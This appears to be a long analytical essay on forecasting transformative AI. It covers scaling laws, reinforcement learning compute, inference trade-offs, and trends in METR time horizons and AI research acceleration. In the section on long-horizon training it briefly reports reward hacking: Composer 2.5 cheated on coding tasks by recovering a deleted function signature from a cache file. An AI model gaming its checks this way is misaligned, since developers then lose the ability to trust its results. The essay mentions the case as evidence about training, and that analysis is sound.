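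His main goal is a model that keeps learning while people use it. Pathway, another company, has similar plans, which its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, discussed with Lorica in *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026). If such a model worked, part of its learning would happen after the training run. Scaling laws for pre-training loss don't account for that learning, and a forecast of training compute could miss much of the relevant computation.

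### What each change would do to a top-down estimate

The table applies these results to the earlier example, in which a model needs about $10^{31}$ FLOP to write a convincing scientific paper. Its figures for the two designs by Chen and colleagues are based on the assumption that the designs' gains keep growing at the measured rate.

| Change | Kind of effect | Effect on the $10^{31}$ FLOP example |
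|---|---|---|
| Linear-attention and state-space hybrids | Mainly cuts the cost of running the model | Little, unless the loss curve also changes |
| Mixture-of-experts | Constant gain of about 2, though some studies find a growing one | At least 2 times lower |
| Boundary operator | Slightly steeper slope | About 2 times lower |
| Growth with the boundary operator | Slightly steeper slope | 4 to 5 times lower |
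| Looping with shared parameters | Small constant loss on fresh text, a gain on repeated text | Depends on how much fresh text is available |
| Mobius | Constant gain at the one size tested, and a lower running cost | Up to 1.6 times lower |
| Diffusion language models | Same formula with different constants | Needs its own fit, with more data per parameter |
| Recurrent networks trained in parallel | Unknown without a comparison with transformers | Unknown |
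| Models that learn during use | Moves some learning out of the training run | The formula no longer covers all the learning |

The largest measured effect is small compared with the factor of 120 that came from refitting Hoffmann and colleagues' data. None of these designs has yet shown an improvement in slope comparable to the transformer's over the LSTM. The figure for growth also depends on extrapolating a trend measured between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP by another eleven orders of magnitude.

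## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as changes of recipe

Developers have also improved their models a great deal without changing the architecture. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other post-training alone. Cursor, which makes coding tools, has disclosed more about a similar approach. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes starting with Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, then doing further pre-training with an emphasis on code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. A few months later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reported a substantial improvement from the same starting model.

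The new recipe changes the training objective, the amount of compute used per token, and how much of the work a developer can defer from training to inference. A forecaster who tracked only the architecture would have missed these changes because the architecture stayed the same.

### Why a loss target stops working

When training rewards good answers instead of imitation, a model can get better at research while its writing becomes easier to tell from human writing and its loss on human text gets worse. A forecaster who waits for the loss to reach the Direct Approach's target might miss a model that is already good enough at research.

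Pre-training loss still matters, because it affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pre-trained transformers with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and took four of the sizes through reinforcement learning on puzzles. For puzzles of intermediate difficulty, their results fit

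$$R = f(L) + g \,\log_{10}\frac{C_{RL}}{C_{ref}}$$

- $R$ is the share of puzzles the model solves at the first attempt.
- $f(L)$ is the score predicted from the pre-training loss $L$ at a reference amount of reinforcement learning, $C_{ref} = 10^{20}$ FLOP.
- $C_{RL}$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. It is larger for models that saw more tokens in pre-training and, to a lesser extent, for bigger models.

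The rank correlation between pre-training loss and the final score was 0.93 at $10^{16}$ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at $10^{20}$. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern on maths problems. Lower pre-training loss also led to better results after reinforcement learning at Cursor, according to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*.

So loss predicts skill well when the amount of reinforcement learning is fixed. If the amount varies, a developer can reach the same score with a higher $L$ by using a larger $C_{RL}$. The target of 0.0167 in the worked example would then be one point on a curve of $L$ and $C_{RL}$ pairs that give the same score.

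The limits of this compensation are less clear. Reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles that Shen and colleagues' models solved at the first attempt, but in the larger models it barely changed the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do. On hard puzzles, it sometimes moved a move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made many wrong moves more likely.

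The Direct Approach can still serve as the upper bound that Barnett and Besiroglu intended, since a method that needs less compute doesn't make imitation any harder. A central estimate also requires judging how far below the bound the true requirement lies. Epoch AI guessed at this gap in 2023 with its factor of 5/7, before there were any reasoning models to measure.

There is also reason to think the gap is large. A scientific paper takes months of thought, most of which never appears in the text. A pure imitator has to produce each token of the paper after one pass through the network, whereas a reasoning model can first write thousands of tokens of rough work. The imitator's task is probably much harder, but a scaling law for loss can't show how much harder.

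### What one training step costs

In one kind of coding task that Cursor uses for reinforcement learning, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to put it back. The program's own tests then check the result.

1. **Generate.** The model makes several separate attempts at the task. In each attempt it reads files, calls tools, edits code and reacts to error messages. One attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.
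2. **Score.** The tests pass or fail. In the method that Shen and colleagues use, the training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each success gets $+1.73$ and each failure $-0.58$.
3. **Update.** The training program makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

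Shen and colleagues count about $2N$ FLOP to generate a token and the usual $6N$ to update on it, for a total of $8N$. Many recipes also run a frozen copy of the model over every attempt to keep the new version from drifting too far from the old one, which adds another $2N$. The formula $6ND$ therefore leaves out a quarter of the compute without the frozen copy and two fifths with it, even if $D$ includes every generated token.

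Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Suppose it makes 16 attempts of 200,000 tokens each (Cursor doesn't give exact figures). At $8N$ per token, this one task takes

$$8 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.2 \times 10^{6}) \approx 8 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

The coding task gives the model 16 pass-or-fail results, while the same compute would cover about 4.3 million tokens of pre-training, with feedback on its prediction of each token.

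Even $8N$ is too low for attempts of this length, because it leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another. In a transformer of width 8,192 with full attention in every layer, these comparisons would take about twice as much compute as everything else. Scoring can also take a lot of compute when a second model does it instead of a set of tests. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts this compute as part of the budget and treats reward quality as another thing developers can scale.

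Each FLOP also costs more money in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, which uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that training runs achieve 15–35% of a chip's maximum speed in pre-training and only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs twice as much. A forecast that converts a budget into FLOP at the pre-training price will therefore overstate how much compute a developer can afford.

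### How reinforcement learning scales

Researchers usually measure reinforcement learning by a pass rate, which can't go above 100%, so its curve has to flatten eventually. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

- $R_0$ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning and $R_C$ the pass rate after spending compute $C$.
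- $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches.
- $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted the curve to the first half of the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. If the chips ran at the speeds Epoch AI assumes, that run used very roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP.

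For their best recipe, $B$ is about 2, so quadrupling the compute takes a model from 20% to 80% of its possible gain, and at ten times $C_{mid}$ it reaches 99%. Training the same model further on the same problems would then be almost useless. Under a power law in loss, by contrast, each further cut takes more compute but always remains possible.

A forecast therefore depends on how the ceiling, $A$, changes. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling, and that it beat the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Raising the limit on answers from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. Doing the arithmetic in the model's final step more precisely raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61 in one recipe, where repeated runs differ by about 0.02. In the finished recipe, the same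 fix made little difference to the smaller model. A forecaster who had fitted the first recipe's curve before the fix would have predicted too low a ceiling, even though such a small change would not count as a new paradigm.

The philosopher Toby Ord is much more pessimistic in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. He compares two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots scores on AIME, a maths competition, against compute for reinforcement learning, and the other plots them against inference compute, which is used to run the trained model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later graph for o3 fits this fairly well, as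 the score rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compares this with pre-training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute. Based on earlier studies, he equates a hundredfold increase in training compute with about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, matching one of those steps would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

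In Khatri and colleagues' formula, a 10,000-fold increase in compute between 20% and 80% means that $B$ is about 0.3, if the curve runs from 0 to 100%. Their own value is nearly seven times higher. The two values aren't strictly comparable, because their 20% and 80% are shares of one model's possible gain, up to a ceiling of 61%, but the difference is large enough to make Ord's figure look specific to one company's early recipe. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a similar point. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the graphs have few points, and Khatri and colleagues' recipe has more than twice the slope of an older standard one. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

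Models have improved a lot since Ord wrote his essay in October 2025. Developers don't publish how much of this came from more reinforcement learning and how much from better training tasks or larger base models, so the improvement doesn't settle the argument.

There may not be one general scaling law. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents from scratch on two video games, using between $10^{14}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP. The raw game score didn't extrapolate well, because the points a game awards don't track learning smoothly. Elo, the rating system used in chess, worked better. They counted one agent as the winner if it scored more than another on the same level. Elo rose by 224 to 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual scale, an agent with ten times the compute therefore wins about four times out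 of five.

But in one of the games, the best model size sometimes fell as compute rose. Zheng and colleagues connect this to a known problem in which learning one skill interferes with learning another, and conclude that scaling laws won't exist for every environment. Elo ratings also compare agents only with one another, so a forecaster would still have to decide which rating counts as transformative.

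### How much of training it takes up

Reinforcement learning started as a very small part of training compute. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it took 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. They add that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Ord reads a chart from Grok 4's launch as showing about equal compute for reinforcement learning and pre-training.

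Cursor seems to have gone further. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training the model took more compute than pre-training its base. According to a launch graphic described in Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went into Cursor's own training. Both reports are second-hand, and the 85% includes some extra pre-training.

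| Model | Reinforcement learning or post-training | Total compute, relative to the original pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of pre-training | 1.04 times |
| Grok 4 | About equal to pre-training | About 2 times |
| Composer 1.5 | More than pre-training | More than 2 times |
| Composer 2.5 | About 85% of the total | About 6.7 times |

The last column shows why reinforcement learning at first brought gains for little extra compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thinks this ends the period of gains for little extra compute. In May 2026 Cursor was training a significantly larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, which suggests that it didn't want to rely on more reinforcement learning alone.

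Shen and colleagues looked for the best split of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In their fitted law, the best share for reinforcement learning is about 20% for models with 50 million parameters and 28% for models with 680 million. Starting reinforcement learning early, from a weakly pre-trained model, wasn't worthwhile. The share rises with the compute budget, so the result is compatible with much higher shares in frontier models, but the largest budget considered was $10^{21}$ FLOP and the only task was chess.

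### Trading training compute for inference compute

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and longer working usually gives better answers. Reinforcement learning made the first reasoning models somewhat better at a fixed length, and it also let them make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Ord estimates that most of their gain came from the longer working.

A developer can therefore reach the same performance with a large model that answers quickly or a smaller one that uses longer reasoning. Villalobos and Atkinson studied several ways to make this trade in 2023. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each method can save about one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference by using more in the other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future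 of Training Compute Thresholds* summarises their work as showing that saving one order of magnitude in training takes one or two more in inference.

MIRI also has a newer measurement, using GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A model trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP needs 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while one trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP needs 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. That is a difference of 1.2 orders of magnitude. MIRI gives 1.4, which doesn't match its token counts.

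Tokens from a smaller model take less compute, however. Suppose both models had Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter in training, and running them takes two FLOP per parameter per token:

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | $10^{25}$ | $10^{24}$ |
| Parameters | 289 billion | 91 billion |
| Tokens to reach 70% | 111,300 | 1.6 million |
| Inference compute (FLOP) | $6.4 \times 10^{16}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ |

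The smaller model needs only 4.5 times as much inference compute. It saves $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in training and uses about $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP more each time someone runs this amount of work, so it uses less compute overall until people have run it about 40 million times. A laboratory that wants a few difficult results should train the smaller model, while a company with a billion customers should train the larger one. Scoring 70% therefore has no single compute requirement, because training with either $10^{24}$ or $10^{25}$ FLOP can be enough, depending on how much compute the model uses at inference.

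The same is true of TAI. If this exchange rate held for the $10^{31}$ FLOP example, a model trained with $10^{30}$ FLOP could write the paper using 14 times as many tokens, or about 80,000. One trained with $10^{29}$ FLOP would need about 1.2 million. The rate can't hold indefinitely, since Epoch AI finds that the trade often works over only a few orders of magnitude before returns diminish. And because TAI has to be widely used, a model that is cheap to train but very expensive to run might not qualify.

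Better recipes also let models perform better with the same amount of inference compute. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, though it warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones may look better on tests than they are in practice. It also notes that reinforcement learning has let models do things that no amount of inference compute would have made possible before.

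The same trade applies to brain-based estimates. If a model with a tenth of the computing speed that Cotra assumes could do the same work by thinking ten times as long, her training requirement would fall by a factor of 63, because it grows as $F^{1.8}$, where $F$ is computing speed. If the longer thinking also made each reward take ten times as long to arrive, the requirement would fall only about sixfold.

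### Whether real training pays for long horizons

Cotra's formula multiplies training compute by the effective horizon length, so lengthening the interval between feedback from one subjective second to one subjective hour raises her central figure 3,600-fold, from $6.5 \times 10^{30}$ to $2.3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP.

Coding agents' attempts already last well over an hour. At her rate of three or four words per second, an attempt of 200,000 tokens lasts about 12 subjective hours, close to the middle of her medium range. But developers are clearly not using tens of thousands of times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

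The formula gives such a large number because it assumes that every data point takes the full horizon. In practice, nearly all of them are next-token predictions. Take a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, and suppose its developer spends the same amount of compute on coding attempts of 200,000 tokens. At $8N$ per token, that pays for about 56 million attempts, or one for every 270,000 predictions. If a share $s$ of all training compute goes to long tasks, then

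$$\text{total compute} = \frac{\text{pre-training compute}}{1 - s}$$

however long the tasks are. When the share is a half, the multiplier is 2. To pay the full factor of 3,600, a developer would have to spend 99.97% of training compute on reinforcement learning.

Cotra considered this possibility. She imagines an agent with a complicated body that has to learn how to move, which takes many short lessons, and also which way to go, which takes a few lessons of 10,000 steps each. With $n_1$ short data points and $n_2$ long ones, the average horizon is

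$$\frac{n_1 + 10^4\, n_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

The average is 1.01 steps if one lesson in a million is long, and about 101 steps if one in a hundred is. Her real-world example is OpenAI's Dota 2 program, which learned with a horizon of about two minutes although a game took about 20. It was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre strategy.

She describes one view on which short-horizon training dominates, because learning to predict gives a model concepts it can apply to other skills with very little further training. Shen and colleagues' results support this view. Pre-training loss largely determined how well their models did after reinforcement learning, and more pre-training made them learn faster from it. But their puzzles were short, with answers limited to 3,072 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that take hours.

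Developers can also shorten the horizon, as Cotra expected them to. In a long coding attempt, one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final score. Cursor's training program therefore inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and checks how the hint changes the model's predictions. It then trains the model to make the improved predictions without the hint. The model gets feedback on that one mistake without waiting for the end of the attempt.

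Other evidence points the opposite way. Cursor needed this method because it was becoming harder to tell which decisions in a long attempt had helped or hurt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that moving to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning taught models to consider more moves but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves. If current models lack the ability to plan over long periods, developers may have already done the part of the training that takes less compute.

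The share of compute going to reinforcement learning has also risen quickly. The multiplier went from 1.04 for R1-Zero to about 2 for Grok 4. If reinforcement learning took 99% of compute, the multiplier would be 100, and most of Cotra's formula would start to apply. Her second view, on which long-horizon training dominates, requires only 1% of the data to come from tasks lasting months or years. If that 1% came from tasks lasting one subjective year, the average horizon would be about 3.7 days, and training would take over 300,000 times as much compute as with a one-second horizon.

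No current pipeline comes near this, but none has had to. Cotra expected long horizons because a model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and half a day of coding doesn't test that. Programming also has unusually good automatic feedback, yet Composer 2.5 still found ways to cheat, such as recovering a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. There is no set of tests to run at the end of a year spent running a company or a research project. Developers would have to find short tasks that teach the same skills, or pay to train on the long ones.

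## Forecasts that assume a steady pace of innovation

A forecaster who extrapolates a scaling law assumes that developers will keep using the recipe behind it. A weaker assumption is that recipes will keep improving as fast as they have so far, whatever the improvements turn out to be. People often confuse the two, partly because Epoch AI's Direct Approach assumes a fixed recipe to estimate the compute requirement and a steady pace of improvement to estimate the date. Either assumption can fail without the other. Developers might keep the transformer and improve it twice as fast, or replace it and continue improving at the old pace.

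Some forecasts assume only that innovation continues at a steady pace. The best known extrapolate time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long human experts take over the same task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which used mostly software tasks, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The calculation doesn't use parameters, tokens or loss. Trends in time horizons, benchmark scores and effective compute are appealing because they already include the effects of past changes in method, so extending them seems to allow for future changes too.

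### Why a trend might allow for new methods

The argument needs four premises:

1. The measured quantity means the same thing whichever method produced the model.
2. The years behind the trend include changes of method as large as those to come.
3. Those changes added to progress at a fairly even rate.
4. Researchers will go on finding such changes at the same rate.

If all four hold, a forecaster doesn't need to know what the next method will be. People extrapolated Moore's law for decades without knowing which manufacturing process would come next.

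Time horizons allow comparisons between different kinds of models because they rate each task by how long it takes a human programmer, at least until models can do nearly every task in the set. Effective compute is less suited to such comparisons because its growth rate depends on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. A rate measured against today's transformers may not apply to whatever replaces them.

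The history behind the trends is short. METR's series starts in 2019, when the transformer was already dominant, so it covers several changes in training methods but no replacement of the architecture. The trend in effective compute that Ho and colleagues measured goes back to 2012 and includes one such replacement.

The changes also probably did not come at an even rate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain to two changes, the transformer and the corrected split between parameters and data. A trend can still look smooth, partly because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Ho and colleagues' main model also assumes exponential growth in efficiency, so it would give a yearly rate even if all the progress had come in two jumps.

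Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Suppose large changes arrive at random, at an average of two per decade. The chance of none in the next five years is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, and the chance of three or more is 8%. But a forecaster doesn't know the average and has to infer it from the two events, which gives a 95% interval of 0.24 to 7.2 changes per decade, or one every 41 years to one every 17 months. If progress comes from a handful of large changes, the past rate is a poor guide to the next five years even when the underlying process hasn't changed.

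The pace of innovation may also change. Researchers find new methods by running experiments, and new methods get harder to find as they use up the easy ones, so a steady pace depends on steady growth in staff and computing power. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in both training compute and human labour to slow. That would slow progress too, unless AI systems took over enough of the research to compensate.

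### Where Cotra's forecast went wrong

Cotra's 2020 report assumed a steady pace of innovation to turn her compute requirements into dates, and its headline forecast centred on the 2050s. Tom Davidson's 2023 update, which added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Both dates now look late to most forecasters. Scott Alexander asked why on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, using John Crox's 2025 comparison of Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements.

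Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year. They expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, which implies growth in physical compute of about 2.8 times. Effective compute actually grew about 10.7 times a year, because physical compute grew 3.6 times and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the error came from algorithms.

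Alexander puts the distance the model has to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant rates, the errors would have had these effects:

| Inputs | Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Physical compute corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 |
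| Algorithms corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 |

This is cruder than either forecaster's model, but it agrees fairly well with Crox's result. When he put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, its predicted date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. The compute needed to match the 2012 model, AlexNet, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because nobody had a transformative model to optimise directly, so improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. Several partly separate problems, such as vision and language, might also each need their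 own advances.

An improvement of 30% a year halves the compute requirement about every 32 months, while the measured rate of 3.0 halves it in less than eight. Even Hernandez and Brown's own figure was only half as fast as the measured rate. That rate is uncertain too, but 32 months is outside even the wide interval of 2 to 22 months that Ho and colleagues gave for language models. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy gains on AlexNet's task, while the frontier of AI still had plenty left. Cotra's trend was reasonable for AlexNet's task but not for frontier AI. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

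None of this required a new paradigm. The error was in what Cotra called "relatively incremental and steady progress", which includes better architectures and learning algorithms. She reserved "breakthrough" for progress that makes an impossible training run feasible, regardless of how novel the method is. By that standard, the switch from LSTMs to transformers could count as incremental.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that some future shift would make the calculation obsolete, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920. In 2026 Alexander judged that no such shift had occurred. Reasoning models changed the training recipe and objective, but he doesn't think they are the kind of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky also argued that if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s to produce transformative AI, researchers would probably find something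 better before then. That argument supports an earlier date even if no new paradigm ever arrives, and so far it has held up better than his objection.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued at the time that Cotra's model should have used probability distributions that could change over time, rather than single fixed values, for the rates at which hardware and algorithms improve. Her estimate of the compute requirement spanned many orders of magnitude, yet she gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as today's median forecast.

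### Time horizons before and after reasoning models

Reasoning models offer a fairly direct test of whether a trend already accounts for a change in method. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, about five years into METR's series. If the series already accounted for changes of this size, the doubling time should have stayed near seven months after the release.

METR had already noticed in 2025 that a line fitted only to 2024 and 2025 was steeper than the one fitted to the longer period, and thought it might predict better. Real programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified gave a doubling time of under three months. But the faster trend rested on six models. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought a much bigger jump was possible, to horizons of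 eight hours by August 2025. Developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning by then, but progress was only about 50% faster than before.

METR's next version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the faster trend remained. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts it at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with 3.3-fold a year on the old trend. Going from a horizon of five hours to one of 167 hours, about a working month, takes 35 months at the old rate and 18 at the new one.

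Cotra, who now works at METR, struggled with the same choice. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median forecast to 24 in case the faster trend was real. By March, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after its predecessor. The 95% interval for that figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the models could do nearly all the tasks and few very long ones remained. The long-run trend predicts about 6.4 hours for that date, which is inside the interval, so this one measurement couldn't rule out that trend, even though it made Cotra's forecast look much too cautious.

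Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated. A single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted poorly for METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), a mathematics index and a general index that combines many benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

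The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no change in the pace of progress. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, which is unlike most of what developers train them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other work may have stayed closer to its old pace.

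The trend therefore broke on the measures that matter most to these forecasts. Its slope became steeper, so the error in a forecast based on the old trend grows every year. After two years of tenfold annual growth, time horizons are nine times as long as the old trend predicts. If the trend had jumped and then returned to its old slope, a forecaster could have treated reasoning models as one more step in a long series. Unlike a loss target, time horizons still work as a measure after the change, and their growth has been roughly exponential since then, but their past growth rate didn't include the effect of the new recipe.

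Alexander treats the change as a "kink" that was probably too small to affect Cotra's model much. That may be right for a forecast covering twelve orders of magnitude of compute, but a kink of the same size could matter much more in a forecast that covers only the progress from a day's work to a month's.

The cause is also less certain than the timing suggests. Epoch AI points out that developers increased inference compute and reinforcement learning at about the same time as models began to write out their reasoning. In the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one commenter thinks the most likely cause is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and also asks whether cleaner training data helped. The commenter would date the break to about mid-2024 at the latest, a few months before o1, so either the break came slightly later or reasoning models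 don't explain all of it.

Forecasters who relied on time horizons responded by changing the slope. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. For this and other reasons, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.)

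By August the group wanted other methods as well. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough for an automated coder, or whether any finite one would be. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons should grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises. Their preferred alternative is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Because an uplift of one means no help, they estimate how fast uplift minus one is doubling, then extend that trend to the level expected of an automated coder. This avoids choosing a time horizon but still assumes that a recent rate of growth will continue.

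### Whether the pace changed again in 2026

The newest evidence on whether AI is now speeding up its own development comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 with access to internal data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of that earlier period came after the break in time horizons, so this looks like a second acceleration.

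The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

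Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The unreleased internal models make a faster rate more likely. Outsiders therefore had little chance of distinguishing these two possibilities, which lead to very different forecasts.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

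Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would mean for algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the growth of effective compute is the growth of physical compute, $c$, plus that of algorithmic efficiency, $a$. If $c$ stays the same while the total doubles, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor $x$ such that

$$c + xa = 2(c + a), \qquad x = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

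Cotra puts $x$ at about 2.5 to 3. The growth factors in Crox's comparison, 3.6 and 3.0, give an $x$ of 3.2, which would mean that algorithms become about 32 times as efficient each year instead of 3 times. The calculation works only if the capability index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute.

Researchers' work would have to speed up more than algorithmic progress does, because they also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, since faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times. On this account, the pace changed because of the supply of research labour, and no new architecture or training recipe was needed.

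How much this changes a forecast date depends heavily on which analysis is right. The millionfold gap in the earlier example, which closes in six years at the old pace, would close in three at twice that pace. Under METR's alternative analyses, it would close in 2.1 to 5.5 years.

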